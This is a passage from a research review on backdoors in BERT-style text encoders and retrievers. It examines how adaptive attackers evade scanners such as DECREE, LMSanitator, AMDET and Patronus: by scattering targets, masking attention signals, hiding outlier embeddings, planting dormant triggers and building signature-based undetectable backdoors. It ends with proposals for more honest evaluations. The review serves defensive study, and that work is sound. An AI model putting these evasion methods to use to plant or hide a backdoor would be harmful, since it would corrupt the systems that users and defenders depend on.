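Detection fell only where the attacker also lost control over the label. A second attack, BToP, followed the same pattern. At one level, the scanner still detected 63% of the models, the ASR was 86%, and 52% of triggered inputs received the expected label. At the next level, the scanner detected none of the models, and the ASR was 32%.

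This is reassuring if the attacker needs a particular outcome, but less so if the attacker only wants to do damage. In the middle row, half the models passed the scan, and the average ASR was still 78%. The averages don't show whether the models that passed had the weakest backdoors. As Wei and colleagues point out, scattering turns a targeted attack into an untargeted one, which can be the attacker's goal with a retriever.

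LMSanitator's runtime filter compares the signs of each output with those of stored vectors, so an attacker could also try to defeat it by choosing an output vector that resembles ordinary outputs. Wei and colleagues found that even an attacker who knew the usual sign of every coordinate could raise the match with clean outputs to only 75%. The chance that a clean input reaches the filter's 80% threshold would then be about 0.05% for a model with 768 outputs. That calculation treats the coordinates as independent, but many of them vary together in a real encoder, so false matches would be more common.

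Scattering should also affect Patronus, the scanner by Zhao and colleagues. It searches for trigger words instead of vectors, but it still finds and confirms a trigger by measuring how similar the word makes different texts.

### Attention concentrated on the trigger

AMDET detects text encoders in which a trigger draws the attention of the other tokens and makes their vectors alike. To hide this, an attacker has to let the other tokens keep more of their own meaning, but the backdoor is meant to override that meaning.

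Wang and colleagues trained 75 backdoored models at each of three levels of pressure to keep the token vectors apart, starting with none. The attack success rates were 100%, 99% and 97.5%, and AMDET detected about 97%, 96% and 97% of the models. Two of the exact recall figures don't match any whole number of models out of 75, so the scan may have left some out.

The attacker gained nothing in this test and lost little. The signal may be hard to hide, or the pressure may have been too weak. The results don't rule out the second explanation because they don't include the token similarity that the attacker was trying to lower. DECREE and LMSanitator also kept detecting backdoors at low pressure, and only stronger pressure revealed the trade-off. The experiment needed at least one pressure level at which the ASR dropped noticeably.

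In the simplified calculation given earlier, the token vectors reach AMDET's cutoff of 0.8 when the trigger supplies two thirds of each vector. A retriever backdoor may need a smaller share, and so could stay below the cutoff, because it only has to change which document ranks first.

AMDET's comparison with a clean reference model may be harder to defeat. An attacker can shrink the difference between the two models on triggered queries but can't remove it, because the backdoor has to retrieve documents that the reference would not. However, a difference just large enough to swap two nearly tied documents can go unnoticed among the differences caused by harmless fine-tuning.

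### Outliers among queries

An attacker who expects an outlier test has to place the embeddings of triggered queries among those of ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues reported in September 2026 that light post-processing of a backdoored E5 retriever cut spectral-signature separation from 46.5 to 29.3, while answers to triggered questions remained just as bad. Backdoors aimed at one document were harder to hide.

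A separation of 29.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 79% if the defender knows which direction is suspicious. Under the same assumptions as the earlier false-alarm table, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean questions would catch about 9 of 30 triggered questions, down from 25. A single target is hard to hide, which fits the geometric floor, since all triggered queries still have to come close to the same document.

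### Forgetting under fine-tuning

Attackers who publish base models usually expect victims to fine-tune them, so many of these backdoors are adaptive in this sense from the start. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on nine classification tasks. Afterward, one version of POR still had an ASR above 90% on eight tasks and 35% on the ninth. Another attack, NeuBA, faded much more, to between 11% and 88%. How well a backdoor survived therefore depended heavily on how the attacker implanted it, even with the same architecture and clean data.

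The table gives the ASR for POR on four of the tasks. The last column shows the ASR after Patronus's repair, which trains the base model to give a text the same embedding with and without each trigger the scan recovered.

| Task | Clean model | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Repair with recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 8% | 100% | 60% | 9% |
| Offensive language | 31% | 100% | 99% | 46% |
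| Spam (Ling) | 4% | 98% | 6% | 5% |
| News topics | 6% | 91% | 73% | 3% |

Fine-pruning removed the backdoor on the spam task but barely affected it on the offensive-language task, so a defender who tested the repair on only one task would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Repair using the recovered triggers was much more reliable, though on the offensive-language task it left the attack success rate 15 points above a clean model's.

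That repair depends on the scan, and Patronus finds most triggers but not all. Zhao and colleagues argue that the missed triggers also stop working because all the triggers map to a shared region. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that texts with different triggers form separate groups in the embedding space. In an encoder with two unrelated backdoors, fixing one would probably leave the other intact.

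An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is inactive at first. The dormant backdoors that Jin and colleagues tested become active only after the victim fine-tunes the model, so the attack fails if the victim uses the model as downloaded.

### Whether evasion is costly in general

These experiments cover very few settings. DECREE's adaptive test used one architecture, one training set and one target image (the main text and the appendix disagree about which). The scattering test on LMSanitator used one architecture and one classification task. In each case, the scanner's designers also acted as the attacker, and mostly tried one direct way of suppressing the signal. A failed attempt of that kind is weak evidence that a defense is robust. It gives an upper estimate of what an attacker must give up to hide a backdoor, because a more inventive attacker may find a way to give up less.

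Average detection rates also favor the defender, because an attacker releases only one model and can choose which. The strength of the best undetected backdoor is therefore more informative than the detection rate over 30 models, but none of the published results include it.

A loss of ASR matters only if it keeps the attacker from reaching their goal. An attacker who relies on frequent user mistakes, as in the grammar-error attack by Long and colleagues, could easily accept DECREE's 70%. The drop would matter more to an attacker with only one chance to trigger the backdoor.

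Nobody appears to have run an adaptive test of DECREE, LMSanitator, AMDET or Patronus on a dense retriever, so the size of the trade-off for retrievers is unknown. It may be smaller, since a retriever backdoor can succeed without moving the query embedding far.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better search might find some of the backdoors that a scanner misses, but others provably cannot be found by any efficient search, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two such results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

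One backdoor design uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two models differ. Each input needs its own signature, so inversion methods have no universal trigger to recover.

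This construction works for any classifier and should also work for encoders, because the hidden branch could return a vector as easily as a label. But it protects the attacker only against a defender without the weights, since anyone who can inspect the network may notice the part that checks signatures.

The other result covers a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer has random weights and where training fits only the layer above. The attacker draws the first layer from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. With that pattern, the attacker can flip the classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require an efficient solution to continuous learning with errors, which no one has found. A similar proof for random ReLU networks assumes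 that sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction in noisy data that involves only a few coordinates, is hard.

The hardness argument depends on the random layer and not on labels, so a similar result probably holds for a toy similarity model built on such a layer. The argument does not apply to a text retriever in ordinary use. Training changes every layer of a transformer, so its weights are not random draws that an attacker could replace unnoticed. The secret change is also a small numerical shift to the input, but a user who types a query can only choose words. Backdoors in retrievers may still be hard to find, even without a proof.

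Undetectable also doesn't mean permanent, since retraining from a trusted base discards such a backdoor along with the suspect weights.

In a 2026 evaluation of sparse backdoors in classifiers, the detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Advantage usually means the share of backdoored cases flagged minus the share of clean cases flagged, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A whole-model scanner with an advantage of 0.12 could, for example, flag 17% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 checkpoints, 10 of them backdoored, that scanner would find one or two backdoors and raise about 50 false alarms. Fine-tuning removed the sparse backdoors unevenly, so it could not make up for the missed detections.

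### What an honest evaluation includes

An adaptive test should report a curve of detection rate against attack success, and continue until either the scanner or the backdoor fails. Clean models need to go through the same scan at the same threshold, because a defender who loosens the threshold in response to evasion gets more false alarms. AMDET's adaptive results include recall but not the false alarm rate.

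The attacks should include cases that the tests above mostly leave out. An untargeted backdoor lacks the single destination that most scanners look for. A trigger such as "author" tests whether a scanner can tell a backdoor from an ordinary word with a strong meaning. Wei and colleagues included common words in their adaptive tests. The attacks should also use topics and grammatical errors as triggers, even if the scanner is certain to miss them, because users need to know what it misses.

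To evade detection, a retriever backdoor should be only strong enough to change the top $k$ results in a large corpus. Test sets that include only backdoors with an ASR above 99% leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

Detection and removal need to be tested on the same models. Suppose a scanner detects 80 of 100 backdoored retrievers and a repair method removes the backdoor from 80 of the same 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 4 retrievers will pass the scan and still have a working backdoor after the repair. If both methods fail on the same models, 20 will. Both success rates are 80% in either case, so they don't show how many backdoors survive both methods. The failures are likely to overlap heavily when the repair uses triggers that the scan recovered.

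People other than the designers should also carry out the attack, with access to the scanner's code and enough time to try several approaches. The designers can then publish the strongest backdoor that evaded the scanner, along with its effect on retrieval before and after the repair.
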